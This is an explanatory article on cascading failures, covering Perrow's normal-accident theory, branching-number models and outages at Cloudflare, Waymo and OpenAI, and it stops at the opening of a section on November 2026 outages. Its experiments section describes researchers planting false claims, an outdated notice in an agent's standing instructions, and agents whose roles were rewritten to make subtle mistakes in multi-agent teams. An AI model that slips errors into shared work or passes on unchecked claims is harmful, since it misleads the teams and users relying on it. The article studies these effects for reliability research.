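# Cascading failure: how one fault spreads through connected AI systems

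## What a cascading failure is, and what theory says about when a fault spreads

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a failure that spreads through a connected system because one part's failure causes others to fail. The best-known cases are in power grids, such as the blackout of August 2003, which spread across a large region of northeastern North America. Cascades also occur in computer networks, banking and industrial accidents, and engineers, economists and sociologists have each developed theories of them. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result. Several agents that pass messages or work to each other form a multi-agent system. Much of the older theory applies to such systems, but not all of it, because it was developed for wires, valves and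 loans rather than text.

### Cascades, common causes and accumulated errors

Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, define a cascade as "a series of dependent failures that progressively weakens the system". Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter for engineers who run large online services, emphasizes positive feedback, in which each failure makes the next one more likely. Both definitions require later failures to depend on earlier ones, so several failures close together in time are not enough to make a cascade.

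Engineers also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the visible breakdown of service. For example, a bug in a currency converter is a fault, the wrong total it leaves in memory is an error, and the invoice sent with that total is a failure. In a connected system, one component's failure reaches the next component as a fault and can start a chain, though many faults never spread this way.

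In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share an input, a supplier or a flaw, and none of them causes another to fail. For example, ten agents that run on one flawed model may all give the same wrong answer to a question without communicating. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, notes that a workforce of independently minded employees has no equivalent of this. A useful test is whether the other nine agents would still have failed if the links between them all had been cut. If so, there was no cascade, and a safeguard that cuts links would not have helped, though using a different model for some of the agents might have.

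A real accident can involve both a common cause and a cascade. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber O-rings at each booster joint, the second as a backup to the first. Cold weather stiffened both, which is a common cause. But *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) also describes the primary ring's failure as leading to the secondary ring's failure, which is a cascade of length two.

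Accumulated error is easy to mistake for a cascade. Suppose a task has five steps and each works 95% of the time, independently of the rest. The whole task then succeeds 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%, but no step has made another fail. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, write that an early mistake "can cascade or accumulate", and the success rate alone doesn't show which has happened. If the first failure always ruined every later step, the task would still succeed 77% of the time, since success requires that no step fail. To tell the two apart, an observer has to look inside the failed runs, where an average of 1.1 steps fail if the steps are independent and 3.1 if the first failure ruins every later step.

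### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist, studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* is an influential account of how small faults grow into disasters.

Perrow argues in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, that any part of a system can fail, because nothing people design, build and run is perfect. He counts the procedures, the operators and the environment among the parts. People know that parts can fail, so they add alarms, buffers and backups.

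The next premise is interactive complexity, Perrow's term for when parts of a system can affect each other in ways that operators did not foresee and cannot easily see. Components may sit close together, share a connection, feed back into one another, or have a state that operators can measure only indirectly. In such a system, small failures will occasionally combine in a way that no designer planned for and get past safeguards that would have stopped any one of them alone.

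Tight coupling is Perrow's term for links so fast or rigid that there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading. The steps cannot wait, their order is fixed, and nothing can substitute for a missing part. According to Perrow's *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), interactive complexity produces the unexpected combination of failures, and tight coupling turns that combination into a cascade.

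Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that typical safety precautions add to a system's complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. He concludes that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have prevented. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent.

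Downer (2010) explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that the rarity of any particular chain of trivial mishaps offers little protection. The odds against one chain may be a billion to one, but a plant with millions of interacting parts has billions of possible chains. If there were exactly a billion independent chains, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per year, the chance of at least one in a given year would be about 63%.

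The Three Mile Island nuclear accident is the model case. In Downer's account, moisture from a blocked water filter tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the cooling system. Backup valves that should have been open were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then failed, and its indicator gave a false reading. Perrow counts four failures, any one of which the operators could have handled alone. Faced with all four, they cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and over half of the core melted.

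Someone could arguably have foreseen this, and some of the evidence comes from Perrow himself. His 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts that in September 1977 a relief valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there cut back the water in the same way. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote memos urging a warning to other plants, but the warning went out only after Three Mile Island. Perrow answers that such signals stand out only in hindsight, because American utilities were sending their regulator some 2,000 event reports a year and no one had a reasonable system for analysing them. This is a fair point about organisations, but it shows only that the accident was hard to foresee in practice, not that it was impossible in principle.

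Perrow's theory of normal accidents also covers fewer cascades than its reputation suggests. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when one component gives way, others follow for reasons everyone understands. Perrow calls this a component failure accident and regards it as preventable. He also doesn't count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill or Fukushima as normal accidents, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. He excludes Chernobyl even though in 1984, two years before it happened, he had expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade.

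The main objection to the theory concerns measurement. Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow defines his two properties vaguely, mostly through examples, and then assigns whole industries a place on his chart. The chart predicts accident rates badly. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners crash very rarely. Mining and much of manufacturing are in safer parts of the chart but have bad safety records. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred the complexity and coupling of some systems from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

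Proponents of a rival school, High Reliability Theory, point to organisations that handle great hazards and seldom fail, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. They credit training, constant attention to small problems and a high priority on safety. Perrow's supporters can reply that normal accidents are rare by definition, so a few decades without one prove little. The political scientist Scott Sagan found a long series of near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. But Leveson and colleagues observe that a near miss can equally show that the defences worked.

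Their own reply to the safe records is more convincing. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting the handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Its safe record therefore doesn't refute a claim about tightly coupled systems. This argument isn't circular, because anyone can inspect the sectors and the spacing without looking at the accident figures. But Perrow has to give up his strongest conclusion, because if engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system, accidents are unavoidable only in particular designs. Redundancy is also just one way to make a design safer. Removing a hazard or separating two parts can reduce complexity rather than add to it.

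Leveson and colleagues also criticize Perrow and his opponents for assuming that accidents begin with a failure, an assumption that affects how a cascade is defined. The Mars Polar Lander was lost without any part failing. Its landing legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded, the software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and the engines shut off above the surface.

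### Load that moves to the survivors

Perrow's theory describes surprising failures, but many cascades in power grids and computer networks follow predictably from load and capacity. When one part fails, its work moves to the remaining parts, which may not have room for it.

Suppose four servers can each handle 100 requests a second and each carry 80. If one fails, the software that shares out the requests sends its 80 to the other three. Each must now carry 106.7, so all three fail, although none had a fault of its own. If each server had carried 70, the survivors would have carried 93.3 and stayed up. Four equal servers can survive the loss of one if each carries no more than 75, but that limit doesn't protect against a second loss. Even at a load of 70, two failures leave the remaining pair with 140 each. Power lines behave similarly, but the physics of the network determines where the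 extra current goes, so it does not spread evenly.

Automatic retries make matters worse. Most software that gets no answer to a request sends it again. Google's engineers work through a case in which a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which come back a second later on top of the usual traffic. It then receives 10,200 and rejects 200, then 300, and so on until it may crash and pass its load to its neighbours. Retries at several layers of a system multiply. If each of three layers tries up to four times, one click can produce 64 attempts on the database at the bottom. In the four-server example, the three remaining servers, at 93.3 requests a second each, have room for only 20 more in total. Retries that add a little over 7% to the traffic would make them fail.

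Such a cascade is also hard to reverse. Google describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and begins to collapse at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the collapse, because most of the servers are already down and each one that restarts is overloaded again. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover. The collapse may take only a couple of minutes, which leaves operators little time to diagnose it.

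### The branching number

Load models require the capacity of every part. A coarser kind of model leaves out the mechanism and uses the average number of further failures that each failure causes. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) shows that, for very large networks, its load models reduce to a generalised form of this coarser model.

The average is usually written λ. Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues (2006), in *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure*, borrow it from the mathematics of family trees and epidemics. A cascade proceeds in stages, and each failure in one stage independently produces a random number of failures in the next, with mean λ. One initial failure therefore leads on average to λ failures in the next stage, λ² in the one after, and so on. When λ is below 1, the expected total, counting the initial failure, is

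1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

At λ = 0.5 the expected total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. A system can therefore look stable while small changes push it towards much larger cascades. When λ is above 1, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can grow until it runs out of parts or something outside the model stops it.

Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for independent random events, then at λ = 0.9 about 41% of cascades stop at the first failure, and a few long ones raise the mean to 10 failures. Even at λ = 1.2, about 69% of cascades that begin with one failure die out by chance. A team that has seen several faults die out therefore has little evidence about whether λ is above or below 1.

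Dobson and Carreras measured λ from 8,864 line outages that one North American utility recorded over ten years. They sorted the outages by time, starting a new cascade after a gap of more than an hour and a new stage after a gap of more than a minute. The 6,254 outages in the first stages led to 1,143 in the second, which gives a λ of 0.18. In the following stages λ rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, then levelled off at roughly 0.75. The average over all stages was only 0.29, because most cascades ended after the first stage. An engineer who relied on that average would expect each outage to lead eventually to about 0.4 more, but late in a long cascade, when λ is 0.75, each leads to about 3 more. The grid weakens as it loses lines, and Dobson and Carreras calculate that reducing λ at an early stage does more to prevent large cascades than the same reduction later.

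Dobson and Carreras sorted the outages by timing, without regard to cause, so lines that a storm knocks out one after another within the hour count as a cascade, even though the storm is a common cause. Their figures therefore probably overstate how much one outage causes the next.

### Dense links, and networks that need each other

A single number also doesn't show who is connected to whom. Economists studied these connections after the 2008 financial crisis. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), by Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi, models banks that owe each other money, so a bank that cannot pay in full passes a loss to its creditors. In the model, more links make the system safer up to a certain size of shock, but the same links spread the damage from larger shocks.

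A simplified example shows why. One bank fails and leaves a loss of 54, and nine other banks can each absorb 10. In a dense network, where the failed bank owed money to all nine equally, each loses 6 and survives. In a ring, where each bank owes only the next, the first creditor takes the whole 54, absorbs 10, fails and passes on 44. Five of the nine banks fail before the loss is fully absorbed. If the initial loss is 108 instead, each of the nine banks in the dense network loses 12 and fails, and all nine fail in the ring too. But if the ten banks had formed two separate groups of five, the second group would have lost nothing.

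This result transfers to AI systems only in part. When creditors share a financial loss, each bears only part of it, and a load of requests can be split the same way. But an agent that sends a wrong figure to nine others passes the whole error to each of them, so dense links do not dilute it. Dense links can help only if the agents check what they receive against other evidence and reject what does not fit.

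Networks can also depend on other networks. In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled pairs of networks, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. They found that losing a critical fraction of nodes makes both networks collapse abruptly, whereas a single network would fall apart more gradually. Xing and Lin similarly describe an AI system as a stack of eleven layers, from hardware and power up to the agents. They expect failures to spread upwards more often than downwards because each layer relies on those beneath it.

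### What makes AI agents prone to cascades

Reid and colleagues call it a "cascading reliability failure" when one agent passes on a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid. They name three conditions that make this likely.

One difference is that agents hand work to each other in ordinary prose. A language model's mistake is often harder to notice than a wrong pressure from a broken valve or no answer from a crashed server, because the model usually still produces a fluent paragraph that looks like any other. Reid and colleagues illustrate the danger of loose handoffs with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot gives the booking agent an accurate summary that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office, as most are, and buys a business-class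 ticket from the wrong city. As with the Mars lander, it is hard to point to the part that broke. A form that required a departure airport would have stopped the booking.

A fault can also spread when all the agents use the same model, because agents with the same blind spots are poor at catching each other's errors. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Those were different models, so switching suppliers may add less independence than it seems to.

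The remaining condition is that no one checks the result against the overall goal. Each agent checks its own piece and every piece passes, but the finished work still doesn't do what the user asked. A table in the same report lists a further influence, which is that language models tend to agree with whatever their peers have said.

It is less certain how much these conditions matter in practice. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected several agents, with coding tools the main exception. So there is little experience from deployed systems, and most measurements come from experiments.

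The branching number still shows how the conditions combine. If each wrong output goes to four agents, and each accepts it and passes it on with probability 0.2, then λ is 0.8 and the expected total is five wrong outputs. At a probability of 0.3, λ is 1.2, and an error can spread through the whole system. Prose handoffs and missing checks both raise that probability. A shared model is worse because it undermines the assumption that each agent decides independently. An acceptance rate of 20% could mean that each agent catches four errors in five at random, or that all the agents catch the same four and none can stop the fifth.

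## Experiments that plant an error in a team of AI agents

The branching number depends on how often an agent accepts a wrong claim and passes it on. Researchers can't derive this rate from theory, so they estimate it by planting an error in a team of agents and tracking its spread. Because they choose where the error starts, they can show that one agent's mistake caused another's, which researchers could not show from the timing of power-line outages. The results range from almost no effect to complete spread, mostly because the researchers planted different errors in different places and counted different kinds of damage.

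### A model of how a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. They track error coverage, the share of agents whose output relies on the claim. In each round, an agent that does not hold the claim can pick it up from any agent whose messages it reads, and β is the chance that one such neighbour passes it on. An agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability δ, which covers forgetting, self-correction and outside checks. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i holds the claim now, the probability in the next round is

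(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)],

where the product runs over every agent j that agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent held the claim and kept it. The rest is the chance that it did not hold the claim and picked it up from at least one neighbour.

While few agents hold the claim, the term in square brackets is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. The pattern of connections then affects the error's growth only through ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of A, a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. In the long run, each round of passing multiplies a signal by ρ(A). Once β and δ are included, each round multiplies the error by about 1 − δ + βρ(A), so a small error grows when βρ(A) is greater than δ.

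In a mesh of five agents, each agent reads the other four, so ρ is 4. Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025 to their mesh runs, so βρ is 1.48, far above δ. If one of the five agents starts with the claim, the full equation gives coverage rising from 20% to 49% after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three.

The 1.48 covers only one round, so it is not a branching number. An agent that holds the claim keeps passing it on every round, for an average of 40 rounds when δ is 0.025. In a network that never ran out of new agents, that agent would pass the claim to about 59 others.

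Xie and colleagues fitted the model separately to each way of connecting five agents:

| Connections | ρ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The chain contradicts the growth rule. Its ρ is 0, so the rule predicts no growth whatever the value of β, yet coverage reached 92%. The paper's appendix confirms that each agent read only the one before it. The eigenvalue shows whether an error can keep growing by returning to agents it has already passed through. That can't happen in a one-way chain, but the error can still travel from the first agent to the last. If each agent passes the claim on with probability 0.92, a single pass reaches the fifth agent 72% of the time and gives an expected coverage of 85%. A designer who relied on the rule would wrongly judge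 every one-way pipeline to be safe.

The rule is not very informative for the other two shapes either. With δ this close to zero, it predicts growth in the mesh for any β above about 0.006, so in practice it mainly detects whether the network contains a loop. The fitted β varies from 0.37 to 0.92, although Xie and colleagues present it as a measure of how susceptible the agents are, separate from how they are connected. They call the rule a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

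The fits also provide little evidence of how often agents correct a falsehood, because the planted item was a meaningless random codeword, which an agent has no grounds to reject. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs with actual false claims, its typical error was about 17 percentage points, compared with 4 for the codeword in a mesh.

A better calculation for chains follows each path from the planted error to the final answer. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly each agent's output changes when its input changes, multiply these responses along every path and add the products. They unroll any loop into a one-way sequence of calls, so the sum always ends. Their method was fairly good at ranking conditions by how far an error would spread, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 for each of three models. The best of the simpler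 methods, which ignored the paths, reached 0.36 to 0.58. The path method was only slightly more accurate than the simpler ones at predicting the size of the spread. The language model that scored the changes was told what the planted error was and instructed to ignore it, so the scoring was not fully blind.

### How far an outdated notice travelled

Xie and colleagues also planted a meaningful claim, a plausible but outdated notice about moving to a new data source. They tested six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents, with three or four agents per team, and put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the frameworks, the notice reached every agent in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, it reached 89% of agents on average. Several teams included an agent whose job was to review the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

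The timing of the notice's spread depended on how the agents were connected. In chains, coverage rose one agent at a time. In stars, it jumped as soon as the hub adopted the notice. In meshes, where all the agents read a shared conversation, the notice reached every agent within three steps.

Where the error started made a much larger difference. In the two star frameworks, a notice planted at the hub reached 100% coverage. When Xie and colleagues planted it at an outer agent instead, coverage was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. An outer agent's error can reach the others only if the hub repeats it, and the hub usually didn't.

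These results are strong, but the notice appeared in the agent's standing instructions, which normally come from the people who run it, so the agent had little reason to doubt it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens after an agent accepts a false claim than of how readily agents accept one. When Xie and colleagues inserted an undisguised false claim as an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final output in most settings. In the worst case, one framework working on mathematics problems, it did so 47% of the time. Claims that they disguised to fit the team's work reached the final output far more often.

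Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to remove with time. On average, an intervention at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, one at step 4 after 2.9 and one at step 6 after 3.9. Later interventions almost inevitably follow more contaminated rounds, so these figures show that more work needs checking but don't show that the agents have become more resistant to correction.

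### From a repeated claim to a wrong answer

Yu and colleagues measured whether the team's final answer was right. They used questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles and made small, fluent changes to the text, such as a different name, date or quantity. They ran six kinds of team on three open Qwen models. When every agent that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six kinds of team. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

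The larger drop is mostly a common-cause failure rather than a cascade, because the agents would all have read the same false sentence even with no links between them. The drop of 2 to 4 points is the better estimate of the harm from one agent's error spreading, at least on this task.

This finding can be right even though a notice reached every agent in five of six frameworks. Xie and colleagues planted an instruction in the first agent, whereas Yu and colleagues changed a fact in one agent's reading while the others still had the correct text to compare it with. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a claim can reach every agent without making the final answer wrong. If four agents all repeat a wrong birth year and the question asks where the person was born, coverage is 100% but the answer can still be correct. Xie and colleagues' own tests are consistent with this, since undisguised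 messages mostly failed to reach the final output.

The drop in accuracy also varied widely between teams, so a small average drop does not mean that a particular team will lose little accuracy. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and an error given to all agents, accuracy in the mesh fell from 38% to 8%. In a team that passed work back for revision over a fixed number of rounds, it fell only from 34% to 28%.

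### What the factor of 17 measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number. These are not the researchers who compared the errors of 350 language models. They planted no errors and compared teams with single agents on the same computing budget. The revised version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They report that "independent" teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, which can easily be misread as meaning that teams make 17 times as many mistakes.

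The factor of 17.2 is an estimate, from the logs of each run, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It cannot be a ratio of failure rates, because single agents failed 53% of the tasks on average and 17.2 times that would exceed 100%. Kim and colleagues report that teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Based on their average success rates, independent teams failed 63% of tasks, or 1.18 times the rate for single agents, while the ratios for the other three structures were below that range, between 0.98 and 1.03.

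The factor of 17.2 comes from independent teams, in which agents exchange no messages and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A mistake can pass from one agent into the combined answer but never to another agent, so this factor doesn't measure agents misleading each other either. Teams whose agents communicate had lower factors: 7.8 when all agents talked to each other, 5.1 for a hub with some direct links between the other agents, and 4.4 for a hub alone.

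Kim and colleagues also tested whether this amplification factor predicted performance after controlling for other properties of the team, and found no significant effect (p = 0.658). The factor appeared to matter more on tasks where single agents already did well (p = 0.022), but that result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. The analysis gave every team of the same structure the same amplification factor, which left only five distinct values, too few to separate amplification from everything else that differs between the structures. The lack of a significant effect therefore doesn't show that spreading errors are harmless.

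### Chain, star and mesh

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared team structures by making one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's role so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. Average scores fell by 23.7 points in linear teams, 10.5 in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other, and 5.5 in hierarchical teams, where one agent oversees others that work together. The ranking was the same with both models.

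The differences between structures are less certain than they appear, because only two systems represented each one. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat systems handled only programming, while both hierarchical systems handled all four types of task. Programming also had the largest average drop, at 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation. Linear teams may therefore appear weaker partly because of the tasks they did.

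There is still good reason to expect a simple chain to do badly, because each agent works from the previous agent's output and may have nothing to compare it with if it is wrong. Huang and colleagues credit the success of hierarchical teams to the top agent, which can choose between several versions of an answer. A mesh exposes more agents to an error, but it can also expose them to a correct alternative. This explains how a chain could have lower coverage than a star or a mesh in Xie and colleagues' codeword runs but the largest loss of quality in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

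The hierarchical result has an important limit, because Huang and colleagues always made a subordinate agent faulty and never the one that gave the final verdict. In Xie and colleagues' star networks, an outer agent's error usually stayed contained, but the hub's error reached every agent. A hub is therefore a useful checkpoint only when it is right itself. A designer with limited resources for checking would do well to check the hub first.

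### Errors that shrink along the way

Passing work between agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on factual topics such as vaccines and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. In the main runs they planted no errors and tracked the mistakes the models made on their own. They split each response into claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported them, from 0 to 1. In the three-agent chains, this score fell by about 36%, from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

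Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Rewriting may remove some correct detail along with unsupported statements. But both scores are supposed to reflect whether claims are true, and they moved in opposite directions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Kim and colleagues found a similar benefit in teams with built-in checks. When a hub compared the agents' work or the agents challenged each other, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where numerical answers are easier to verify. Teams whose agents worked independently, without such checks, made slightly more errors than single agents. Huang and colleagues found that planted errors sometimes improved a team's results, by up to 12.1% when a debating team judged the quality of texts.

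### Whether stronger models resist better

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, that these problems get worse as models improve. They passed 5,760 invented credit applications through four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate. In chains of small models, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while in chains of models with 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to whichever agent decides first.

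The evidence does not fully support the conclusion, because Bajaj and colleagues planted no error and ran all four agents in a chain on the same model. The near-total agreement could mean that later agents copied the first, or that the same model reached the same judgement four times. To tell which, one would have to compare this agreement with that of four agents that had not seen each other's decisions.

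Larger models did better in some of their other results. They write that sensitivity to the order of the agents persists or grows with model size, but changing the order shifted the approval rate by up to 59 percentage points for small models and about 21 for large ones. When four agents instead voted independently and a fifth made the decision, the smallest model approved about 98% of applications regardless of credit score, while a 70-billion-parameter model still distinguished good risks from bad.

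Huang and colleagues' results show that such a comparison can easily mislead. When they rewrote an agent's role to make it faulty, teams lost 18.2 points with GPT-4o and 11.4 with GPT-3.5. The larger loss doesn't show that GPT-4o, the stronger model, resisted errors less, because the faulty agent also ran on GPT-4o and was better at following the instruction to make subtle mistakes. When Huang and colleagues inserted the errors directly, using GPT-3.5 to write them in both cases, the losses were nearly equal, at 11.3 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-3.5.

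Yu and colleagues found that their largest Qwen model was the most accurate in every kind of team before they added errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received an error. The runs don't isolate the effect of model size, because a higher starting score leaves more room to fall and the runs differed in prompts, judges and other settings.

Using more capable models has therefore not been enough to protect a team, but the claim that it makes cascades worse is unproven. None of these comparisons used a leading model of late 2026 in the team. A fair test would give the same error to the same team, change only the model that receives it, and check whether the agents had the evidence to recognise the error.

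## Incidents in deployed systems

After a real failure, unlike in an experiment, engineers have to trace the damage back to its source. Some companies then publish their findings with a timeline, and these reports are the best evidence of how faults spread through deployed systems that contain AI. The most detailed reports cover the infrastructure around AI models rather than interactions between agents.

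### Cloudflare: a data file that crashed a network

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. A machine-learning model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model uses a file that lists the traits, or features, to check. Cloudflare sends an updated version of this file to all its machines every few minutes because bots change their tactics quickly.

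Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. A query used to build a file of features listed columns without specifying a database. Before the change, the query had access to only one database, but afterwards it had access to a second and returned duplicates. The file grew from about 60 features to more than the 200 that the software reading it could accept. That software also routed customers' traffic, and it crashed instead of rejecting the file, so visitors to many websites saw an error page. *Post-Mortem*, a blog's account of the outage, lists ChatGPT, Spotify and X among the sites affected.

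Other Cloudflare services depended on the software that had crashed. A data store called Workers KV began returning errors, and so did Access, a login service that relies on it. Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human, stopped loading, so most customers could not log in to the control panel for their own sites.

The outage combined a common-cause failure with a cascade. Each traffic machine crashed because it had read the same bad file, so isolating the machines from each other would not have helped. Those crashes then caused Workers KV and Access to fail. A traffic machine that rejected the oversized file and kept the previous one could have carried on working. Cloudflare says it will now check files it generates itself as strictly as it checks customers' input. Its software had accepted the file because of where it came from, much as agents in Xie and colleagues' experiment accepted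 an outdated notice in their standing instructions.

The fault was hard to diagnose because Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence. They reduced the damage at 13:05 by routing Workers KV and Access around the fault, and restored an earlier version of the file worldwide at 14:30. A backlog of logins, made worse by retries, then overloaded the control panel for almost another hour. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

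The bot detector passed on a wrong output, though it did not start the outage. On an older version of the traffic software, nothing crashed and every request received a bot score of zero. Where customers had set rules to block bots, those rules accepted the wrong score as valid and would have turned away real people. Neither the detector nor the rules would have reported an error.

### Waymo: too many cars asking for help at once

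On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that a car may also request confirmation that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests rose sharply. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

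A queue like this can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Waymo has not published the real figures, but suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars normally send 10. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait half an hour for an answer.

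The power cut was a common cause of the requests, but it doesn't fully explain the stopped cars. Waymo writes that the same procedure had worked in smaller outages, so a car that met a dark signal on an ordinary day would probably have received a prompt answer. In December the cars delayed each other because they needed the same staff, although they exchanged no messages. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also physically blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

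Waymo ended the problem by pausing the service, directing cars to pull over, and returning them to depots in waves. AI played a more direct part here than at Cloudflare, because the driving software's caution created the load. Each request may have been sensible, but together they exceeded what the staff could handle. Waymo's remedy is to give the cars information about regional outages so they can proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also means staff will check less when street conditions are most unusual.

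### OpenAI: a monitoring tool that locked out the engineers

OpenAI runs its models on large clusters of servers managed by a program called Kubernetes. One part of Kubernetes, the control plane, administers each cluster, while the servers in the data plane do the work, such as answering ChatGPT users. The data plane can mostly run without the control plane, but services need the control plane to look up each other's addresses.

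On 11 December 2024, OpenAI engineers rolled out a service to collect more detailed data on the state of the company's clusters. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the service made every server send requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If the work per request rises in proportion to the number of servers, the total load rises with the square of that number, so a cluster with 20 times as many servers has 400 times the load. This helps explain why a trial on a test cluster had shown no problem. The control plane failed in most of the large clusters.

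The damage was slow to appear because each server kept copies of the addresses it used most. The copies expired over about 20 minutes, while the rollout continued to more clusters. This kind of delay normally helps operators, but here it also hid the failure from them. Once the copies had expired, servers had to look up addresses again, which put even more load on the control plane.

Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 pm Pacific time, the same minute in which customers first noticed a problem. They had to remove the new service, but they needed the control plane to do it, and it was too overloaded to respond. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new administrative requests and adding capacity to the control plane, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. A faster diagnosis would therefore have saved very little time.

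The AI models played no part in this outage, which could have happened to any large online service. But it supports Perrow's claim that precautions can create new kinds of accident. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) points out that OpenAI had added the monitoring service to improve reliability. Waymo's confirmation requests were also a precaution. Neither case shows that such precautions do more harm than good, because the accidents they prevent go unreported.

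### The outages of November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, serious technical failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). The published explanations point to separate failures, at least two of which were cascades within one organisation, although many people suspected a single cause and some blamed AI.

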